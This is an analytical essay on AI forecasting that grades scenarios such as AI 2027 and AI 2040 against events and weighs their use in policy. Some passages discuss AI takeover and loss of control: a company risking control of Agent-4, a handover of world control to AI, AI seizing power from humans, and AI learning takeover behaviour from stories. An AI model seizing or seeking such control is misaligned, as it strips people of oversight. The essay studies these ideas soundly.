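Without such a list, people choose the history that seems most relevant to them. Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that this choice explains much of the dispute over whether AI will transform society. They call those who expect this transformation "transformationalists" and those who doubt it "skeptics". In their view, the two camps are divided by three questions that technical knowledge can't settle: whether non-biological intelligence is possible, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and whether innovation will keep accelerating.

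Each camp also has confident and cautious members. Vinge treated the transformation as inevitable, while Bostrom treated it as probable if progress continues and superintelligence is feasible. Some sceptics dispute the growth curves that transformationalists use. Others, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, think nobody can usefully forecast so far ahead.

Forecasters who expected runaway growth and forecasters who expected growth to level off have both gone wrong by assuming they knew which curve it would follow. In the early 1900s the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling, and he extended this pattern to technology and even thought. He expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. A century later Theodore Modis, a leading critic of Kurzweil's forecasts, fitted an S-shaped curve to the spread of the internet and concluded that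 use would level off at about 72% of people, though he said this number was only illustrative. In the United States it is now about 92% and still rising.

Kurzweil says that he and Modis disagree only about when the S-curves will level off. That difference is much larger than it sounds, because the early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential. Economists say that research productivity has been halving about every 13 years. Sceptics can take this as evidence that progress will slow, and transformationalists as a reason why millions of AI researchers would make a large difference.

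Fisher and Severini are right that past trends can't settle the long-run question, and their point also applies to surveys. Bostrom relied on expert surveys instead of Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments, but about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the people who did the polling. Fisher and Severini's argument is weaker for short-range forecasts, which have dates and numbers. Two people with opposite views of history can agree on what AI should be able to do next December, then check whether it can.

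### How Kokotajlo's first scenario did

*What 2026 Looks Like*, which Kokotajlo published in 2021, has had the most time to be tested against events. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed exceptions. Kokotajlo predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would beat humans at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't materialise.

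The two developments Kokotajlo dated came sooner than he expected, by about three years in the case of Diplomacy. He erred in the other direction on propaganda, and later confirmed in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts that he had acknowledged this miss. The sample is small, but it suggests that he underestimated what machines and governments would do and overestimated how easily machines would influence the public.

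Alexander isn't a neutral judge, because he went on to write *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. He also graded the post informally, without counting all its claims or comparing it with what other well-informed people expected in 2021. If many of them would have written something similar, the post's accuracy is better evidence that this group understood AI than that Kokotajlo has unusual foresight. The post is still impressive, because many of the events it described sounded like science fiction to most people at the time.

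### How *AI 2027* has done so far

AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, in more detail. For each numerical prediction, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates how fast events moved compared with the scenario. A score of 100% means events kept pace with the scenario, and 50% means they moved half as fast. The group averaged the scores within each category, then combined the categories, and got about 65%.

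| Scenario's prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by the middle of the year | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company's revenue reaches a rate of $18 billion a year | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June | OpenAI reached this in October |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | The lead was 0 to 2 months |
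| AI agents impress people but bungle tasks and struggle to find users | Broadly correct, though coding agents may have been slightly more reliable |

The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, which the group didn't want to dominate the result. Time horizons, which matter a great deal to the forecast, scored 66% when compared with a graph that the group had published with an error in it, or 104% when compared with what its model predicted at the time.

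The lowest score, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research, which *Second Thoughts* called the most important part of the forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the number was misleading. They said they had since decided that AI was helping researchers less in early 2025 than they had assumed when they wrote the story, so most of the shortfall came from a wrong starting point and not from slow growth. That explanation is fair, but it still counts against the scenario. If they misjudged how much AI was helping when they published, they had a poor basis for predicting when it would take over.

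AI Futures Project turned the grade into a new forecast by lengthening the scenario's timeline. The scenario was published in April 2025, and its takeoff begins about 21 months later and runs through 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, those 21 months become 32, so the takeoff starts at the end of 2027 and, by the same adjustment, ends in the middle of 2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group moved the whole takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

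In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its grade to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% as his working figure. Some of the increase may reflect faster progress, but the group had also dropped old predictions from the calculation, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025, where the scenario had done badly. Removing low scores raises the average even if progress has not sped up.

The August review also found larger mistakes about society. In the scenario's section for mid-2026, titled "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together, which doesn't seem to have happened. The estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind was close to the measured gap of seven months. The group's biggest numerical error was in how important the public would consider AI. The survey it chose shows no increase, but AI seems much more prominent than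 a year earlier, so the group suspects that it chose a poor survey question.

A grade below 100% doesn't necessarily mean that *AI 2027* failed as a forecast. According to a note its authors added, 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later. They therefore thought from the start that events would probably move more slowly than in the story. Readers who took the title as a firm prediction will judge the scenario more harshly, and the authors are partly responsible, since they added the note more than seven months after publication.

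The group's own dates have moved in both directions, getting later during 2025, slightly earlier by August 2026, and earlier again in November. This is a good sign, because forecasts that always move the same way suggest that the forecaster keeps ignoring something. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that many people who shortened their forecasts in November, after METR's report on Anthropic, should have done so months earlier, when the companies described their own pace. He still puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

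Outside assessments are harsher when they compare the scenario with actual work. Naam calls some of the group's predictions stunningly accurate, but his figures for real work at OpenAI and Google are far below the task lengths in *AI 2027*. A grade based on revenue, benchmarks and data centres can't resolve this objection, because all three could match the scenario while AI still failed at the messy parts of research.

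*Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay predicting AGI by 2027, has had a similar record. *situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) lists three of its major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would fade, and its failure affects the essay's argument about competition between countries.

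### What Gary Marcus got right

In 2025, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry's claims, published one of the best-known attacks on *AI 2027*, titled *The “AI 2027” Scenario*. He described the scenario as a chain of longshots. He doubted that AI agents would be "great" at AI research by the end of 2025, as it required, and thought that any delay there would push back everything after it. He expected general intelligence to arrive years, if not decades, later than the scenario predicted.

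He was right about the end of 2025. The team that wrote the scenario concluded that AI was by then helping a lot with coding but much less with the rest of AI research. A randomised trial by METR had found that experienced programmers took longer when they could use early-2025 AI tools.

His longer delay looks less likely than it did. In surveys, Anthropic's staff estimated the speed-up in coding at 1.25 times in September 2025 and 4 times the following April, though the AI Futures Project thinks employees probably overestimate it. The group also cites preliminary results in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging which research ideas would work, on tasks with checkable answers. Marcus had said it would be astounding if agents contributed fundamentally new ideas to AI by the end of 2025. These results don't show that agents have done so since, but they do suggest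 that the delay in the early steps has been closer to months than to decades.

Marcus also tried to calculate the scenario's probability. He assumed it required eight independent events, each with a 5% chance, and got about 4 in 100 billion. The arithmetic is correct, but like other calculations of this kind, it ignores that the events could share causes and that the scenario could come about in other ways.

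Marcus's more lasting objection is that the story gives little detail about how OpenBrain makes each new agent better than the last. Companies can generate unlimited practice problems in mathematics and programming and check the answers automatically. Marcus points out that nobody knows how to do the same for questions such as how a war between India and Pakistan would unfold. This is still a good reason to doubt that skill at coding will quickly spread to everything else.

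### Whether forecasters have been too slow or too fast

Panels of forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average chance of 2.3% that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. In July 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, which met the gold-medal standard. The experts' forecast was closer, but a single result can't show that 2.3% was unreasonable, since events that unlikely do sometimes happen.

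Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Todd counts his own March 2025 forecasts among those that were too slow. *hurtling through 2026* (2026), by another forecaster, reviews ten predictions made in January, with five months left before they were due. One of them, that AI couldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal, seemed to have failed already, although the case was more ambiguous than it first appeared.

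Other scorecards seem to show the opposite. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve prominent predictions, and by August 2026 only one of the five with a final result had come true, the one about the Olympiad gold medal. The four failures all expected too much:

- that AI would make radiologists obsolete
- that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
- that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
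- that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

*2025 in AI predictions* lists similar failures, including a forecast of a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. These problems are among the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics.

The scorecards differ partly because they cover different people. The Ledger covers the best-known public predictions, which are rarely cautious. They also treat lateness differently. If an executive says that something will happen in six months and it takes twelve, the Ledger records a miss, while Todd records a small error. He estimates that people would have done well to assume that whatever AI company leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen. The Ledger's method is more useful for deciding whether to believe a deadline, and Todd's for deciding whether to prepare.

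Forecasters can also overestimate AI progress on one measure while underestimating it on another. In a survey about AI in 2025, respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. The same people underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. Exponential growth bias might explain the revenue error, but it can't explain why they overestimated the test score.

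### What the grades can't reach

All these grades cover the period before the supposed jump. Nobody has tested a forecast of what happens after AI takes over AI research, because that hasn't happened yet. One reader of *Second Thoughts* described *AI 2027* as two stories, with fairly normal progress until early 2027 and then an enormous leap, and argued that getting the first right doesn't imply getting the second right.

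How much the approach should change someone's mind depends on what people with rival views would have predicted. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion. If people who expect one and people who don't would have predicted the last eighteen months equally well, the estimate should stay at 20%. If those months were one and a half times as likely under the explosion view as under the other, it should rise to about 27%. The original article on Second Thoughts claimed that the two views don't diverge until AI is about as capable as people. Lifland objected that useful evidence will appear earlier, though it will need careful interpretation, and the article's writer softened the claim. The best early evidence will probably be measurements of how much AI speeds up research, because a feedback loop should show up there first.

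Past errors are also discouraging for forecasts of what would happen after a jump. Kokotajlo and his colleagues came closest on computing power, revenue and the abilities of AI systems. They did worse on propaganda, public concern and the Chinese government's response. Almost everything people want to know about the period after a jump would depend on how the public, companies and governments react, and on decisions made by AI systems that nobody has yet observed.

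Some evidence suggests that skill at ordinary forecasting doesn't automatically extend to conditional questions, which begin with "if". The best AI forecasting systems now match or beat top human forecasters on standard questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about late 2025, they did significantly worse, apparently because they didn't fully understand the task. Experts consulted for the article expected gradual improvement and thought that AI was still behind the best human forecasters on such questions. People may not have the same difficulty, but forecasting the world after a sudden change also means answering a conditional question. We can't judge how well people do this from their records on ordinary questions.

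## What the scenarios have been used for, and the dispute over their value

People use scenarios of sudden change from transformative AI to predict events, find what they had overlooked, test policies and persuade others. Some uses require more accuracy than others, so a scenario that predicts events poorly can still be a good test of a policy.

### How accurate a scenario has to be

An official deciding when to have an emergency plan ready needs dates and probabilities. If she staffs an office for 2027 and takeoff starts in 2030, she pays for three idle years, but if she waits until 2030 and takeoff starts in 2027, she has no office when she needs one.

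Someone looking for overlooked considerations only needs a scenario to be possible. In one of Kokotajlo's war games, players thought of a lie detector, and the idea helped expose an assumption about treaties. People can then check the idea outside the story, for instance by asking a neuroscientist whether such a device could work.

A scenario used to test a policy can have the wrong dates, but the reactions in it have to be believable. If a treaty works only because nobody in the story looks for loopholes, it has failed the test, even if the rest of the story is right.

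A story can persuade people whether or not it is accurate. But readers who act on it are treating it as a prediction, so anyone using it to persuade honestly has to either meet the standard for predictions or say plainly that it isn't one.

### Writing a policy into a story

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, calls its way of testing policies "scenario scrutiny". In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the group asks anyone who proposes a policy to write a plausible story in which that policy makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether everyone in the story is acting in their own best interests. If a government would gain by breaking an agreement, the story has to show it trying to do so.

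In one worked example, the group imagines that Congress passes a law in 2026 making AI developers legally liable for the harm their systems cause. The group then follows the events of *AI 2027* to the point where OpenBrain must either keep using Agent-4, and risk losing control of it, or give up its lead over China. The law may have prevented some risky product releases earlier, but it has little effect on this decision.

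The result depends on the scenario. If the main danger is criminals misusing AI, the courts will still be there afterwards, and the prospect of paying damages could make developers more careful. The group accepts this. Its test shows which future a supporter of liability has in mind, so people can argue about how likely that future is. For a policy meant to help only a little, the group suggests asking how far the writer had to depart from their usual expectations to write a story in which the policy mattered.

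The group also found a mistake in its own thinking while writing a story in which the United States and China agree to pause before either has a superhuman coder. Neither country could verify that the other had paused, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. The group added a crash programme to the story to build it, and gave verification a higher priority in its real policy work. This is good evidence that the method can improve a plan, although it comes from the people who promote the method. The lesson applies whenever the jump happens, since inspectors would need the technology for a pause in 2035 as much as for one in 2028.

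Passing the test is weak evidence for a policy, because a writer can usually find some story in which the policy works. The AI Futures Project compares the exercise to making builders submit a blueprint, which helps a client reject bad bids but doesn't settle who should get the contract. The assumption that people follow their interests can also fail. One reader objected that recent American tariffs and export controls seemed to come from ego or whim, and that a public insult from China's leader could change American policy without changing anyone's incentives. The group allows irrational behaviour if the writer explains it, but it is hard to know how much to include.

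### A scenario of what should happen

The AI Futures Project applied the method at full length in *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 with the subtitle "Plan A". It presents the story as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but isn't listed as an author, explains the rules in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). America makes only good choices, while every other country behaves as it naturally would and cheats when it would benefit.

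The deal depends on controlling AI chips. Only a few companies can design or make them, so the two governments can direct new chips to licensed data centres open to inspectors from both countries. They trace older chips through customer records and electricity use. The authors estimate that this would find 98.5% of the chips and that the monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop.

The remaining 1.5% helps determine how long the slowdown can last. The authors assume that each country hides as many chips as it can and uses them for a secret military project. They calculate that such a project would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. They also expect the agreement to weaken over time, as nuclear treaties have, and chips to improve until a small laboratory could train a dangerous system. So they want the world to finish its safety work in about ten years.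 They reached that figure largely by asking how each side would cheat, the kind of question scenario scrutiny is meant to raise.

The slowdown would still be very fast by ordinary standards. Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". A footnote in *AI 2040* says that world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, which works out to roughly 70% a year. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. This cautious path is far more disruptive than the forecast by Karger's economists, who expected 3.5% growth with the most advanced AI they were asked to consider.

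Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, report that the authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. Kokotajlo gives about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments follow the plan. These figures imply a 4–17% chance that governments follow it and avoid catastrophe. Such odds would be a serious weakness in a prediction, but a plan can be worth pursuing if the effort makes success more likely or if parts of it help on their own. Kokotajlo favours several smaller steps that could be useful without a treaty, such as tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and limiting AI companies to using about 20% of their computing power for research.

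### Desirable, likely or merely convenient

When the group published *AI 2040*, a consultant it had paid to criticise drafts posted the remaining objections. The group had asked for the post but didn't review it. The consultant's main complaint was that *AI 2040* is an optimistic forecast, rather than a plain forecast or a set of recommendations, so readers can't tell whether an event is in the story because the authors want it, because they think it realistic, or because people could easily be persuaded to aim for it.

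In the ending, researchers turn AI alignment, the work of giving AI systems the goals people intend, into a mature science in 2038. People begin to trust AI systems in 2039 and hand over control of the world to them in 2040. The consultant thought this was far too quick for most people to understand or consent to. The authors might agree but believe that nothing slower is politically possible; readers can't tell from the story. The story also fits five centuries of progress into five years, a pace the consultant doubted anyone wants. A group known for its concern about safety could make slower progress look unrealistic, because even its ideal future moves so fast.

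The authors partly answer this in their announcement, where they write that the story is what they think should happen and is "plausible enough to aim for". Kokotajlo also explained in his interview with Rodriguez that the pause could continue indefinitely if researchers hadn't solved alignment, so 2040 isn't a deadline for the handover. This answers the objection about the date better than the wider one, because an event can be plausible without being desirable, and readers still have to guess whether each event is meant to be plausible, desirable or both. The consultant had urged the authors to remove all dates after the deal, which would have helped, but they put one in the title. They could also have stated beside each major event whether they would choose it if politics were no obstacle.

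### Who has read them, and what changed

*AI 2027* has had an unusually large audience for a technical forecast. Rodriguez and Cox write that millions of people have read it, including the American vice president, J. D. Vance. He had a personal reason to be interested, since Kokotajlo's team has him winning the 2028 election, though Kokotajlo told Sun that this was only a best guess. The fact that Vance read the scenario doesn't show that it changed a decision. Better evidence would be an official explaining how it changed a specific policy.

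Such stories also may not persuade the people who matter most, because detail that convinces specialists can put politicians off. In the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter wondered who the scenario was for, writing that politicians neither know nor care about ideas such as acausal trade, a theoretical form of cooperation between parties that can't communicate. Semafor reports that people who want faster AI development had already criticised the plan and dismissed the belief that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity.

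Investors are another audience. In February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research published a memo about a "2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", and some people said it moved the market. Timing alone is weak evidence, because share prices move every day for many reasons. The case would be stronger if shares in the companies that the memo described as vulnerable had fallen much further than shares in similar companies within hours of its publication, with no other news to explain the difference. Even that wouldn't show that the memo's forecast was sound, because traders sell when they believe a story or expect other traders to believe it.

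### An illusion of certainty

A story has to choose one event at each point, so it conveys more certainty than its writers have. The AI Futures Project lists this among the drawbacks of its method. It would be awkward to write "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" in the middle of a narrative. Readers also can't see which details the rest of the story depends on. The group warns that writers can mislead themselves too, because a future they have described at length becomes easier to imagine than the ones they haven't.

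Kokotajlo's remedy is to write more scenarios, so that readers see how the future could branch. That helps only if the branches diverge early enough. *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* differ in what governments do, but in both, an intelligence explosion is imminent by about 2030 unless someone prevents it. Reading both could make someone more certain of that shared premise, which is the one sceptics dispute.

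Some people reject the format. In an online exchange about the future of AI, one critic declined to write a scenario, saying that he sees the future as a cloud of possibilities that gets harder to map the further ahead he looks. A detailed story would suggest confidence he doesn't have in a particular model of events.

One defender replied that people often think better when they have a specific story to discuss. In his disagreement with the critic, for example, he found it hard to see how AI systems could quickly gain power from humans without seizing it. Every story he tried to tell about a quick but peaceful transfer seemed implausible to him. If the critic told one, they could find the step they disagreed about. Another defender wrote that he also sees a widening range of possibilities, but loves writing scenarios anyway.

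The critic is right that a single path is a poor summary of a range of possible outcomes. But a range is hard to prove wrong, and it may include outcomes that no believable series of events could produce. Writing out one path is a way to check whether an outcome could be reached. Forecasters who distrust stories can still be held to account if they publish probabilities for particular dates, which show the spread of their estimates as well as the centre.

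### Forecasts that help themselves come true

Forecasts can also change what they describe. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about chips. Companies and investors then planned around it, and each firm had to keep up or fall behind. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

Kokotajlo told Sun that this objection keeps him awake at night a little. He worries that AI companies will use *AI 2027* to raise money, or cite the scenario's Chinese rival as a reason to cut corners on safety. He argues that they would find another excuse if the scenario didn't exist, and that the public has to know about a danger to avoid it. He compares staying silent to not mentioning a cliff because the bus driver might accelerate. But if companies would behave the same way regardless, the benefit has to come from voters and governments, and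 so far there is little public evidence that it has.

The consultant who criticised *AI 2040* saw the same risk in its treatment of China. The scenario starts from distrust between the two countries and builds a treaty that works without trust. The consultant thought this made racing look normal and restraint look naive. Both governments might instead become cautious because AI disrupts their domestic politics. A verified treaty would still be useful in that case, but a writer who assumes a race may overlook easier ways to avoid one.

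Another version of the worry is that AI systems might learn from stories about AI takeovers and behave accordingly. In his conversation with Sun, Kokotajlo compared this to finding raccoons in the machinery of a rocket. Engineers should remove them, but nobody should board a rocket built so carelessly. His point was that if a few frightening stories in the training data can make a system dangerous, its developers have larger problems than the stories.

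Scenarios can also have the opposite effect. If a frightening scenario leads governments to slow AI down, its dates will turn out wrong partly because people took it seriously. Someone who scores the scenario only by comparing its dates with events can't distinguish this from an ordinary mistake.

### Choices that a story leaves out

Critics whom Sun cites argue that *AI 2027* hides how much influence people have, and that its authors' credentials make disaster seem inevitable. The scenario's second ending, in which a committee votes to slow down, is one answer to these criticisms. *AI 2040* answers them more fully because its whole plot depends on decisions by governments.

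A scenario about choices can still leave some out. One reader of *AI 2040* was surprised that the American government never considers taking over the AI companies. The reader argued that the government has the legal powers to do so, and that politicians would find it an attractive answer to public anger at Silicon Valley. Taking over the companies may be a bad idea, but readers who are given a detailed set of options are likely to compare those with one another and may never think of one that was left out.

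### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think planners should stop organising policy around a single jump. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI's benefits and harms come mainly from its use, so however fast AI research moved, society would change only as quickly as people began to use its results.

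The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to the essay, quotes much of the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor had examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Caution is often justified. For example, one company's tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

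They also explain why faster research may not remove the delay. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better than any human at chess within hours, because it could practise against itself and a lost game harmed nobody. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on the road can kill people. New drugs and economic policies would also take time to test, however clever the AI, because society limits how quickly anyone may experiment on people.

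Many people can also adopt a technology without using it much. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should build resilience, meaning the ability to cope with whatever happens. To stop fraudulent emails, for example, they would improve spam filters and browser warnings, since a model that can write an honest email can also write a dishonest one. They oppose policies that keep powerful AI in a few hands, because these concentrate the market and create single points of failure. They don't try to plan for the more distant future, arguing that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for factories but not for electricity or computers.

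### The answer from those who expect a jump

The AI Futures Project replies that the most eager users set the pace of adoption, not the most careful ones. A hospital may take months to approve a new tool, but 76% of doctors in one study already used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, often without involving their institutions. This figure is weaker evidence than it seems because it measures how many doctors use AI, not how much of their work depends on it. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about working hours applies here too.

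The group's argument about AI companies is stronger. These companies face little regulation, know their own systems well, and can use a new model for research as soon as it works. If AI research speeds up at these companies first, hospitals' caution won't delay it. METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled is consistent with this, though it doesn't show that other industries will soon follow.

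The same disagreement arose over *AI 2040*. The consultant argued that someone shown today's AI test scores ten or twenty years ago would have expected AI to have already transformed the world. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI's contribution to AI research is itself an effect on the real world, and probably the most important one.

Both sides could be right about what they study, because AI might improve abruptly inside a few companies while most workplaces change slowly. Sarma and colleagues note that some people find this combination especially worrying, because outsiders would see little of this progress until a company released its systems.

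The two camps also disagree about when an uncertain risk deserves attention. Narayanan and Kapoor think the probabilities people give for an AI catastrophe are too poorly grounded to guide policy, since there are no similar past events to count and no precise model. In response, the AI Futures Project points to early March 2020, when some people expected the new coronavirus to keep spreading and others thought that prediction rested on too many unproven assumptions. Waiting for certainty would have wasted the weeks when preparation was easiest. The group concedes that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing. Its example therefore supports some preparation for uncertain dangers, but can't show how much preparation the risk from AI deserves.

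The best argument against relying on resilience alone comes from Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which says that agreements to share power have to be made before the explosion. A company or country has more reason to sign while it might still lose the race than after it has won. Narayanan and Kapoor would reconsider once the world they describe has arrived, which is sensible if change takes decades but would be too late for such agreements if it takes two years.

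The camps agree on many practical steps. The AI Futures Project calls Narayanan and Kapoor about 75% allies, since both sides support transparency, whistleblower protections, incident reporting and international cooperation. *AI 2040* also tries to prevent a monopoly by letting more companies and countries catch up. The hardest disagreement is over whether to slow the leading developers, because doing so would have serious downsides if no jump were coming.

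### Acting without a trusted forecast

Governments can make some decisions without knowing which camp is right. For example, a measure that helps in both a long plateau and a takeoff is worth considering either way. Unlike scenario scrutiny, which tests a single plan, scenario planning involves writing several different futures that a plan might face and preparing for each, without first choosing the most likely. The Centre for Future Generations wrote its five scenarios for this purpose. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes them as a guide to decisions under deep uncertainty, where people can't agree on the probabilities.

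Robust decision-making is a more formal version of the same idea. Analysts test each policy against many futures and look for one that does reasonably well in all of them. A common measure is regret, the gap between a policy's result and the best result any policy could have achieved in that future. The scores below are invented, with regret in brackets.

| Policy | AI spreads slowly | AI spreads fast without a jump | Sudden jump | Largest regret |
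|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait and react | 90 (0) | 50 (25) | 0 (50) | 50 |
| Build expertise and safeguards | 80 (10) | 75 (0) | 30 (20) | 20 |
| Restrict AI now | 40 (50) | 60 (15) | 50 (0) | 50 |

Building expertise has the smallest worst-case regret, though it is the best policy in only one future. If the other two futures are equally likely, it also has the highest average score unless the chance of a jump is above 58%. Officials who put that chance at 5% could therefore agree on a policy with officials who put it at 50%.

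People who agree on how likely a jump is can still reach opposite conclusions from the same table if they disagree about how bad it would be. Suppose a jump would be a catastrophe unless governments had already restricted AI, so that building expertise scores −1,000 in that future instead of 30. Restriction then has the better average score whenever the chance of a jump is above about 2.6%.

In a review that language models largely drafted under human direction, Sarma and colleagues try to sort real policies in this way. They recommend that governments hire people who can evaluate AI systems, track what those systems can do and maintain forums for international coordination, whatever the timeline. Strict near-term safety rules make sense mainly if powerful AI is close, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs depends on it being further off. They also describe the risks of acting too early.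 Badly designed rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors, and a small chance of catastrophe can be used to justify almost any precaution.

Different problems also call for action at different times. A model that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a security concern as soon as it exists, even before release. Support for workers can wait until jobs start to disappear, but only if the system for delivering it is ready by then. Laws on unemployment insurance and retraining can take years to pass.

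Sarma and colleagues advise against setting thresholds that automatically trigger a response. AI systems have already passed professional exams and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, but none of them alone caused a dramatic change in policy. They also admit that if the shortest forecasts are right, many of their recommended preparations won't be finished in time, so they want governments to begin at once with measures that are quick to carry out.
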